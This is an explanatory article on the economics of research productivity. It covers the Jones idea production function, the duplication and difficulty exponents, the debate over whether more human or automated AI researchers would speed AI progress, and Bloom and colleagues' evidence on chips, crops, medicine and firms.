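# Do more AI researchers produce proportionally more ideas? The economics of research productivity

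## What research productivity is and how economists model it

Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort that produced it. Economists use it to study how much a field gains by adding researchers. If a field triples its researchers and gets three times as many ideas, research productivity has held steady. If it gets only twice as many ideas, research productivity has fallen by a third, even though the field is moving faster than before. Economists developed the tools for studying this in work on national economies and have since applied them to computer chips, crops, medicines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

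### What counts as an idea

Whether more researchers produce proportionally more ideas depends on how ideas are counted. Papers and patents are the easiest to count, but the counts reflect effort as much as results. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that patent filings also change with the law. Economists have sometimes used patents to measure what goes into research and sometimes to measure what comes out. For several kinds of software, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the number of people publishing in a field to measure research input. If the number of authors and the number of papers in a field both double, that doesn't show whether the field is advancing twice as fast.

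Growth economists mostly count ideas as proportional improvements in a measured technology. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that the units of ideas are "troublesome", and define a steady flow of ideas as whatever produces steady exponential growth. Each new idea then raises income, crop yield or chip density by a constant percentage. Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, therefore counts as a constant flow of ideas, even though each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings combined. Bloom and his colleagues admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

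For AI, the technology usually measured is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a better method lets a developer reach the same performance with half the computing power, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of this measure, based on the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. The paper adds that a fuller measure would also include how well models perform practical tasks and would allow for gains that depend on model size.

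Many familiar scores need converting before anyone can use them this way. A 50-point gain in a chess program's Elo rating, for example, is not a percentage of anything. Epoch AI converted the rating gains of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains. For such cases, Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the scale on which exponential growth in research effort should eventually bring exponential growth in the technology. The choice matters because the same history can look like steady progress on one scale and a slowdown on another.

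"Idea" can also mean a conceptual advance, a new insight or method that makes possible what more data, computing power and tuning of existing methods would not. One example is backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct all the connections together. Another is attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of every other word in a passage as it processes a given one. The large language models of the 2020s rely on it. Borderline cases are debatable, because almost any advance builds on something older.

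Conceptual advances and proportional improvements overlap, but measuring one does not measure the other. Both appear in the data on the chess engine Stockfish. Its efficiency rose between 2013 and 2024 through many small gains and one conspicuous jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A count of accepted changes to the program would include the neural networks as only a handful of entries among thousands, but the jump they produced is obvious on a graph of efficiency. Backpropagation and attention have no comparable record. An advance may also barely affect any measured series for years, until other people learn to exploit it.

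### Research effort

Research effort (S) is the quantity of research input at a given time. A headcount leaves out equipment and gives a gifted researcher the same weight as a mediocre one, so Bloom and colleagues instead divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives a number of "effective" researchers. A laboratory that spends $30 million a year when such workers earn $150,000 has 200 effective researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or machines. If a field hires its best people first and pays later recruits less, the later recruits add less to S. This method adjusts for ability only to the extent that pay reflects it, and Erdil and colleagues cite work suggesting that pay may not reflect it closely enough.

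Deciding where a field's boundary lies is harder. For computer chess, one could count the people working on the leading programs or every researcher in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so the choice can considerably change the measured return. A count of programmers would also miss growth in experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to study the falling price of artificial light, but they gave up because work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they could not assemble a matching data series on research.

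Suppose that a technology improves by 20% a year with 100 researchers, and that ten years later it still improves by 20% a year, but with 400. Each researcher now contributes a quarter as much progress as before, so research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Moore's Law follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

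### The Jones model

Economists model research with an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of progress to current research effort and to how far the field has already advanced. In Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. Research productivity is then constant, and a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever. A government that permanently enlarged the research workforce would permanently raise the growth rate.

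The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicted this prediction, and he proposed a modified version. In the notation that economists now commonly use, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency or chip density. Its growth rate is the proportional improvement per year.
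- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. It differs from field to field and has no bearing on whether returns diminish.
- S^λ is research effort raised to the power λ (lambda), the duplication exponent, which governs how strongly progress responds to more effort at one moment.
- A^(−β) is the drag from past progress. The difficulty exponent β (beta) governs how fast progress gets harder as the field advances.

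Both exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If λ is 0.5, one percent more research effort raises the pace of progress by about half a percent. For large changes, the increase in pace is calculated by raising the multiple of researchers to the power λ. Doubling the researchers immediately multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and tripling them multiplies it by about 1.73. Tripling the pace immediately would take nine times as many researchers, compared with three times as many if λ were 1.

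A value of λ below 1 mainly represents duplication. Two groups may try the same experiment or solve the same problem independently, so the field gains only one result from the work of both. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Mathematically, λ can also be above 1. Bloom and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Michael Kremer that researchers might make each other more productive, which would put λ above 1.

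Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two opposite ways that past progress can affect new research. Researchers may stand on the shoulders of their predecessors, using old discoveries to make new ones, or they may be fishing in a pond where the easy fish have already been caught. The exponent β measures the net effect. When β is zero, the two effects balance in the sense that each further percentage gain takes the same effort as the last, which is Romer's case. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help researchers make larger absolute gains, but those gains grow more slowly than the level of technology, so each further percentage gain takes more effort. When β is above 1, even absolute gains of a fixed size become harder, so the next extra bushel per acre takes more work than the last.

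Both exponents can make research productivity fall, but for different reasons. Suppose that a field has 100 person-years of labor to use and that λ is 0.5. If 100 researchers do the work in a single year, the field gets 10 units of effort net of duplication (the square root of 100, for one year). If 10 researchers do it over ten years, the field gets about 32 (the square root of 10, for each of ten years). The larger team gets about a third as much from the same labor, although it finishes nine years earlier. Now suppose that λ is 1 and β is high. Later ideas are harder to find, but the technology's final level depends only on the total number of person-years, so spreading the work over more years doesn't raise it.

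So better coordination might recover some of what a field loses through λ, but the loss through β results from progress itself. The speed of expansion may matter too. Bloom and colleagues suspect that λ is lower over short periods than over long ones, because a field that doubled its research within a year would duplicate work and run short of talent, problems that a gradual expansion could partly avoid.

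### The return to research effort

Over longer periods, what counts is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, the return to research effort. It follows from the equation in a few steps. Suppose that technology and effort both grow at constant rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the product S^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant as well, so the boost from rising effort has to cancel the drag from rising difficulty exactly. The boost grows at λ times the growth rate of effort and the drag at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives the result that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives for the whole economy:

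growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If r is 1, tripling effort every year also triples the technology every year. If r is 0.5, the same tripling multiplies the technology by only the square root of 3, about 1.7, each year. The table covers four pairs of exponents.

| λ | β | r | Immediate gain in pace when researchers double | Yearly growth of the technology when effort triples every year |
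|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 41% | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 41% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 9 times |

Research can therefore involve heavy duplication and still have a good long-run return, provided that ideas get harder to find only slowly. The fields in the top two rows of the table would look the same during steady growth and would differ only if effort changed abruptly.

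If the field in which both exponents are 0.5, with effort tripling every year, doubled its researchers overnight on top of that trend, its pace of progress would jump by 41%. Faster progress would bring the field to harder problems sooner, so after about fifteen months the pace would be only 17% above its old trend, and it would keep falling back toward that trend. The technology would still end up twice as advanced at every later date as it would otherwise have been. In general, a lasting doubling of effort leads to r extra doublings of the technology but raises its growth rate only temporarily.

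If the same field instead keeps its effort constant, it continues to progress, but at a falling rate. The technology improves by a factor of 2.4 in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.6 in the third. After five years it has improved by a factor of about 14, compared with 243 if effort had kept tripling. If β is above zero, constant effort leads to a falling growth rate, whatever the value of λ.

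Steady growth also makes the exponents hard to measure separately. When research effort and technology both rise smoothly, the data determine the ratio of λ to β but give very little information about either one alone. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 as a benchmark and assign all of the diminishing returns to β. That is harmless for deciding whether research productivity has fallen, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of a sudden hiring spree. Erdil and colleagues find that in many data sets, no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Few people believe that research is useless, so the data probably cover too short a period, or are too noisy or too smooth, to show its effect. Published values of r therefore deserve caution, and the estimates for AI are few and disputed.

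### Diminishing returns, total output and the wider economy

When λ is between zero and one, adding researchers speeds up total progress, even though each contributes less on average. If λ is 0.5, a field with a hundred times as many researchers progresses ten times as fast, and its average researcher contributes a tenth as much as before. The extra researchers can still be worth paying for because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. A better chip design costs the same to discover whether one factory adopts it or a thousand do. Chipmakers kept expanding their research staffs while research productivity fell, and Bloom and colleagues think this was plausibly because demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the expense.

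How soon AI could transform the economy depends partly on these exponents, because AI systems might come to do AI research themselves. In the simplest version of the argument, which Epoch AI sets out, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. If they run twice as efficiently, the same machines do twice as much research, and that doubling of effort eventually leads to r further doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, each round yields more than the one before, and in the model, growth accelerates without limit. If r is below 1, each round yields less and progress slows.

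The argument leaves out experiments. If researchers, human or artificial, must run large tests to learn which ideas work, a fixed stock of computing power may limit their progress however many of them there are. The argument also depends on how efficiently AI systems run, whereas much of the available evidence concerns how efficiently they are trained, and one can improve without the other.

Rapid progress in AI research would not produce equally rapid growth in the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it quite possible that automating intelligence will push US growth above the roughly 2% a year of the past 150 years, but he expects the large gains to be delayed by "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do and that limit the value of everything they can do. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than they did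 in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run. On his account, growth accelerates only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

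## Four views on what more AI researchers buy

Everyone in this debate expects extra AI researchers to achieve something, but they disagree about how much faster the field would move and whether a shortage of people is what limits it. Some economists and scientists expect growing effort mostly to sustain the present pace, because ideas get harder to find. Others expect progress to speed up greatly, especially once AI systems do the research themselves. Another group thinks that experiments and computing power are scarcer than people. The prominent AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun believe that AI lacks a few new ideas, and that money and hiring do not reliably produce them. Several people hold parts of more than one of these views.

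### Ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones and his co-authors reason from the historical record. In a study with Bloom and others, Jones found that research productivity fell in other industries, products and firms, as it had in computer chips. Better tools did not prevent the decline in chips, where designers had faster computers every decade. If AI resembles these fields, its laboratories need to increase staff and spending rapidly just to keep improving their models at a steady rate.

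François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, thinks the same pattern holds for science in general. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he points out that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years during the twentieth century. But he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He concludes that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

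To explain why, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with the same amount of effort available, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that this effort allows. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet describes the decline as exponential, although these averages drop much more from the first researcher to the second than from the second to the third. He adds that the model requires a finite pool of discoveries. With an unlimited pool, progress would be proportional to effort.

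The linear progress Chollet describes may be closer to the economists' steady exponential growth than it sounds, because the economists count each doubling of a technology as one equal step. On that scale, both describe a field where steady progress requires exponentially growing effort.

He then applies the argument to an AI system that researches AI and rewrites its own code. Each discovery helps the system find the next one faster, but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total value of its discoveries therefore approaches a ceiling, and so does the speed it gains from them. Such a system could keep progressing at a linear rate only if its computing power grew exponentially. The ceiling follows from the assumed decline in value, so the model is not evidence that a ceiling exists. Chollet also allows that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries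 are waiting. That early period could matter most if AI research is still near its beginning.

Chollet's website summarizes his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* as tracing the idea of an intelligence explosion to a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how recursive systems behave. In a 2019 interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he said that recursive self-improvement is real, but that no system exists in isolation and improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck.

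Chollet later added a note to his 2012 post, pointing readers to *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, an essay in *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. He thought their evidence supported his hypothesis. According to UnHerd, Collison and Nielsen paired Nobel-winning discoveries at random and asked leading scientists which of the two was more significant. For physics, 93 researchers from top departments made the comparisons. The graph ends with the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by then (excerpted in Marginal Revolution, 2018). The essay concludes that "science has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent" (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation). Since the Nobel committees honor roughly the same number of discoveries every year, the survey compares the best work of each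 decade and leaves out most of what other scientists achieved.

People who find this record persuasive, including Charles Jones, can still expect AI to matter a great deal. But the record gives them a reason to doubt that a larger workforce alone would change the pace of AI research for long.

### Automated researchers could outrun the difficulty

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that AI could improve faster than the difficulty grows. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they expect that a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones soon after building AI systems that can do all the work of a laboratory's remote research staff. That would start a feedback loop in which better software lets the same chips do more research. If each round of improvement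 comes faster than the last, the result is what they call a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new hardware.

Whether the rounds speed up depends on the return to research effort, r, which they estimate by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Suppose the efficiency of AI software had doubled every six months while the number of researchers doubled every year. Efficiency would have doubled twice for each doubling of researchers, so r would be 2 and the loop would accelerate. If efficiency had doubled only every two years, r would be 0.5 and the loop would fade.

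To estimate how quickly AI software becomes more efficient, Eth and Davidson start with Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The price of running a model of a given quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months after November 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running. Efficiency gains in other kinds of software varied widely. Training became twice as efficient about every 16 months for image recognition and about every four months for the board game Go, but nearly half of the general families of algorithms in another study hardly improved over several decades.

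They conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They also think that efficiency figures miss much of the progress. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots far more useful, but measures of computing power hardly capture that improvement. However, they measure effort by the number of human researchers, and experiment compute grew over the same years. If part of the progress came from that growth, extra researchers alone would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

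Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to an explosion. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. They expect both to slow progress without necessarily stopping the acceleration, because better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computation that experiments and training runs need. In their argument, ordinary software improvements, made by a research workforce that grows as the software improves, would be enough without a sudden leap or new paradigm.

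The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument from AI to technology as a whole. They estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This difference matters little while AI contributes almost nothing to research, but that changes quickly once AI's contribution is comparable to that of human researchers.

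Suppose AI systems do one unit of research work and people do 100, and the AI contribution grows tenfold each year while the human contribution grows by 5%. Total effort rises by about 14% in the first year, 83% in the second and 430% in the third. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such growth would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

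Their estimate of AI's growth combines three trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed by about a factor of three each year, and improvements made after training add perhaps another factor of three. Multiplied together, these give a more than thirtyfold increase in effective computing power each year, which is how fast training compute alone would have to grow to match the gains in capability. A model trained with thirty times as much effective computing power does not necessarily do thirty times as much research, so this figure should not be read as growth in the number of researchers.

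### Experiments and computing power set the limit

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, asks what happens when intelligence becomes abundant but other parts of research do not. He treats research as a large set of tasks. People do some and machines do others, and the pace of progress is an average of output across all the tasks.

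The result depends on the kind of average used to combine the tasks. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and the output of one rises without limit, their ordinary average also rises without limit. Their harmonic average, which gives more weight to low values, never exceeds 2 because the other task's output is still 1. The harmonic average corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

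With a harmonic average, Jones's model gives a simple limit on what infinitely capable machines could achieve:

greatest increase in pace = 1 / (h × ρ)²

Here h is the share of research spending that currently goes to human labor, which he puts at about two thirds. The symbol ρ (rho) is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people would still have to do.

- If people keep all their present tasks, perfect machines raise the pace by a factor of only 2.25.
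- If machines take over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit is a factor of 4.
- If they take over half, it is a factor of 9.
- If they take over 90%, it is a factor of 225.

These limits apply to a fixed research budget and describe the immediate effect, before further progress makes the remaining problems harder. Jones concludes that bottlenecks "can defeat the power of genius". A data center full of brilliant artificial scientists would not speed up a field tenfold unless they could do more than about half of the work people now do. By the same formula, raising that share from half to 90% raises the limit 25-fold, so the last few tasks matter a great deal.

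His evidence for a harmonic average comes partly from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how members of research teams combine their abilities in hundreds of fields. That work compared people with one another, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. He also points out that in his own profession, economics, a computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

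Jones allows that superintelligent machines might enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, because nearly all the work in those fields is thinking. AI research is hard to classify this way. Its product is software, but researchers usually have to train models to learn whether an idea works, and a training run takes time and computing power regardless of who designed it.

Suppose a researcher on one project spends 10 days of each month thinking and writing code, then waits 20 days for an experiment whose result determines what to do next. Thinking and coding 30 times faster shortens the cycle from 30 days to a little over 20, so the project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Hiring more people to think about the same experiment would not shorten the wait.

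Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar problem. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee joined the company, each as skilled as the original and able to think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labor. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies.

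Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. The group's estimates of the overall effect still differed widely, and Forethought summarizes them as a pace 2 to 20 times faster.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
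| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times |

The researchers disagreed on whether the advantage would grow or shrink. The first and fifth expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods, whereas the fourth expected tenfold progress at first but only about threefold over a decade.

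Much of the disagreement was about how much more researchers could do with limited computing power if they planned well. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to a factor of ten. Small experiments need little computing power, and the time it takes to write their code usually limits how many a laboratory can run, so having many more researchers would help a great deal there. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which might not have improved GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-4. Another researcher said that extra engineers can slow a project down, because they have to review one another's code and may struggle to divide up the work.

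In the Jones model, a 900-fold rise in effort that doubles the pace implies a duplication exponent (λ) of about 0.1, and one that raises the pace twentyfold implies about 0.44. These values reflect duplicated work, shortages of computing power and, over the longer periods, growing difficulty, so they are not estimates of λ alone. Even the most optimistic of the five expected progress to rise far less than in proportion to labor. The sample was small, and the participants came from the interviewers' own professional contacts. The interviewers think the answers best represent researchers who already expected fairly rapid progress.

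### A few new ideas are missing

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks computing power is no longer the main limit on new research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the world now has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which concentrates on research and had no product on sale at the time.

In Sutskever's account, AI researchers from about 2012 to 2020 tried many different things and looked for interesting results. Then they learned that training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power reliably gave better models. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk investment, whereas telling researchers to go and discover something guarantees no results, so from about 2020 to 2025 they spent their money on scaling. He thinks the data for this will run out, and that a further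 hundredfold increase in scale would improve models without transforming them.

He thinks the deeper problem is that AI models generalize far worse than people do. They need many more examples to learn a skill, and they apply what they have learned less reliably. He expects current methods to make some progress and then peter out. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is five to 20 years away.

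If Sutskever is right about the industry, it can hire quickly without producing many new ideas, because the new employees mostly work on what everyone else is already doing. Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from running a million copies of him. Sutskever did not know, but he was sure that returns would diminish, because research benefits from people who think differently. As a partial remedy, he suggested letting several AI systems see which approaches the others were pursuing, since competition might push them to try something else.

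Sutskever argues from history that new ideas need only modest computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64 processors from 2017, which he estimates are equal to about two current ones. He accepts that computing power was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people had good ideas but could only test them in demonstrations too small to convince anyone.

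Patel objected that the transformer became important only after other people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas may need a lot of computing power to learn which of them is the next transformer. Sutskever replied that his company had raised $3 billion and that its research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. The historical examples support Sutskever on what it takes to invent a method, but they provide less evidence about what it takes to recognize a good one among many.

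Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also believes the industry is working on the wrong problem. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that large language models are a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). He described the staff Meta had hired for its superintelligence project as entirely focused on such models. If he is right, a company can spend billions on new researchers and get no closer to superintelligence, because they are hired to extend a method that cannot reach it.

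LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world works and predict the consequences of actions. In Seoul in October 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from such systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). He argued that the physical world is still hard for machines, even though language turned out to be easy. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

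To Sutskever, the way people learn mathematics and programming suggests that some general principle of learning remains undiscovered. People learn both more efficiently than machines do, even though these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He gives less weight to the comparison with teenage drivers, because evolution may have given people excellent vision and movement, a large advantage that has little to do with learning.

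LeCun told *Wired* that language models were becoming very good at writing code but would not lead to human-level intelligence, in remarks quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Even if he is right, the people who expect acceleration could be right too. If coding time limits small experiments, as the Forethought interviews suggest, language models could help researchers find the method that replaces language models.

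Both men also have a stake in the argument, since each runs a company founded to pursue a different approach. LeCun's raised $1.03 billion, so neither can think money is irrelevant to finding new ideas. They mainly complain that the industry puts its money and people into too few directions. That is a weaker claim than saying that adding researchers has no effect on breakthroughs. If a thousand more researchers each pursued an unusual idea, the chance that one of them found the missing principle might rise considerably.

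Chollet treats the same problem as a form of diminishing returns. He assumes that there is a finite number of possible paradigm shifts and that every researcher spends a little time looking for them. A larger workforce then finds more of them, but each new one matters less than those before it. One researcher Forethought interviewed was more hopeful. This researcher expected a shift comparable to the transformer within three to ten years and thought abundant AI labor would make the exploratory work much faster.

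### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities and facts that researchers could in principle measure. The answers can combine in different ways. For example, progress could be slow even with a low β if researchers cannot get enough computing power, and a million AI systems that can do everything human researchers do might still duplicate one another's work.

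| Question | Answer that would make extra researchers more valuable | Answer that would make them less valuable |
|---|---|---|
| How large is β, the difficulty exponent, in AI? | Small enough compared with λ that r exceeds 1, as Eth and Davidson think likely | Large, so that growing effort mainly sustains the pace, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields |
| How large is λ, the duplication exponent? | Close to 1, because new researchers explore different ideas | Close to 0, because they think alike or follow the same recipe, as Sutskever fears |
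| How easily can labor replace computing power? | Easily, through smaller and better-planned experiments | Poorly, because experiments take a fixed amount of computing power and time, as most of the researchers in the Forethought interviews believed |
| Do breakthroughs behave like ordinary ideas? | Yes, and a larger workforce finds them sooner | No, because they depend on a few people working outside the dominant method, as Sutskever and LeCun suggest |
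| Do AI systems count as researchers? | Yes, and the research workforce can grow by orders of magnitude, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect | Only in part, because the tasks that they cannot do hold back the rest, as in Benjamin Jones's model |

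## Whether ideas are getting harder to find across the economy

People who expect AI research to need growing effort just to maintain its pace rely heavily on one economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published its final version in 2020. They found falling research productivity in chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole. Critics mostly accept that research effort has grown enormously but dispute how the paper measures progress and what caused the decline.

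### How the measurement works

For each field, Bloom and colleagues choose an outcome that research is supposed to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and calculate its yearly growth rate. They divide that rate by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. They base that wage on the pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree.

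They divide research spending by a wage because skilled workers become more expensive as an economy grows. Suppose a company's research budget rises from $10 million to $40 million while the wage doubles from $50,000 to $100,000. The budget then funds 400 researchers instead of 200. If the company's product still improves by the same percentage each year, research productivity has halved. Measured per dollar instead of per researcher, it would appear to have fallen by three quarters.

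Bloom and his co-authors study individual products because some economists had defended Romer's model against Jones's criticism by pointing out that a growing economy also makes more kinds of products. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and can improve as fast as before. Research productivity would then fall in national data even though it was constant for every product. Testing this explanation meant finding out whether research effort had also risen within single product lines.

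### Computer chips

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's Law as an unusually steady measure of progress. A doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years is equivalent to continuous growth of about 35% a year, and the paper treats that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at chipmakers and their equipment suppliers rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

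The size of the decline depends on whose research one counts. Bloom and colleagues found a factor of 8 with a narrower definition of semiconductor research, 26 with a broad definition that gave less weight to conglomerates, and 347 for Intel alone. When they replaced transistor counts with the productivity growth of the whole semiconductor industry, they found declines of between 5-fold and 13-fold from 1975 to 2011. Every version shows a substantial fall, but the estimates vary too widely to treat 18 as a precise figure.

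### Crops, medicine and companies

For agriculture, Bloom and his co-authors tracked the yield per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat from 1969 to 2009. They preferred this to the yield per farmer, which tractors can raise without plant breeders. Research on seeds grew 6-fold to 23-fold, depending on the crop. Research productivity fell in all four crops, most of all in corn, where yields also grew more slowly toward the end of the period.

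Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides, makes the declines smaller. For cotton, research productivity then rose by about 1.3% a year, so the researchers' own data contain an exception to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. They also considered whether farmers had moved onto poorer land, which would hold average yields down, but rejected this explanation because the acreage of some crops had shrunk and land quality would have had to deteriorate implausibly fast.

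For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the years of life gained as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. It measures research effort by counting scientific publications, because data on spending for each disease were not available. By this measure, research productivity for cancer as a whole fell only 1.2-fold. When only clinical trials are counted, it fell 4.8-fold for all cancers, 23-fold for breast cancer and 25-fold for heart disease. Publications are a poor measure of effort, because researchers can divide the same work into more papers. Research productivity for cancer also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field's productivity can rise for years before it declines.

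They checked whether these fields were typical by studying publicly traded American companies, using growth in each company's sales or workforce as the outcome. Among 149 companies with four decades of sales data, research effort rose about 14-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 40. In census data on manufacturers, research productivity fell 7.8% a year. It fell 6.0% a year when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages, so the wage adjustment does not explain the decline. Company data are a weaker measure of ideas than transistor counts or crop yields, since a company's sales can slow because a competitor does well.

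### The whole economy and the difficulty exponent

For the US economy, the outcome measured is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has slowed. Bloom and his co-authors calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 5.1% a year. The economy therefore has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

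They also estimate the difficulty exponent (β) by dividing the yearly decline in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology, assuming a duplication exponent (λ) of 1. For chips, 6.8% divided by 35% gives a β of about 0.2. For the US economy, 5.1% divided by roughly 1.5% gives a little over 3. The crop values in the table are rough calculations that use the four crops' average yield growth, about 1.5% a year, for each crop.

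| Outcome | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Yearly fall | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% | about 7 |
| Soybean yields, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% | about 5 |
| Wheat yields, seed research, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% | about 4 |
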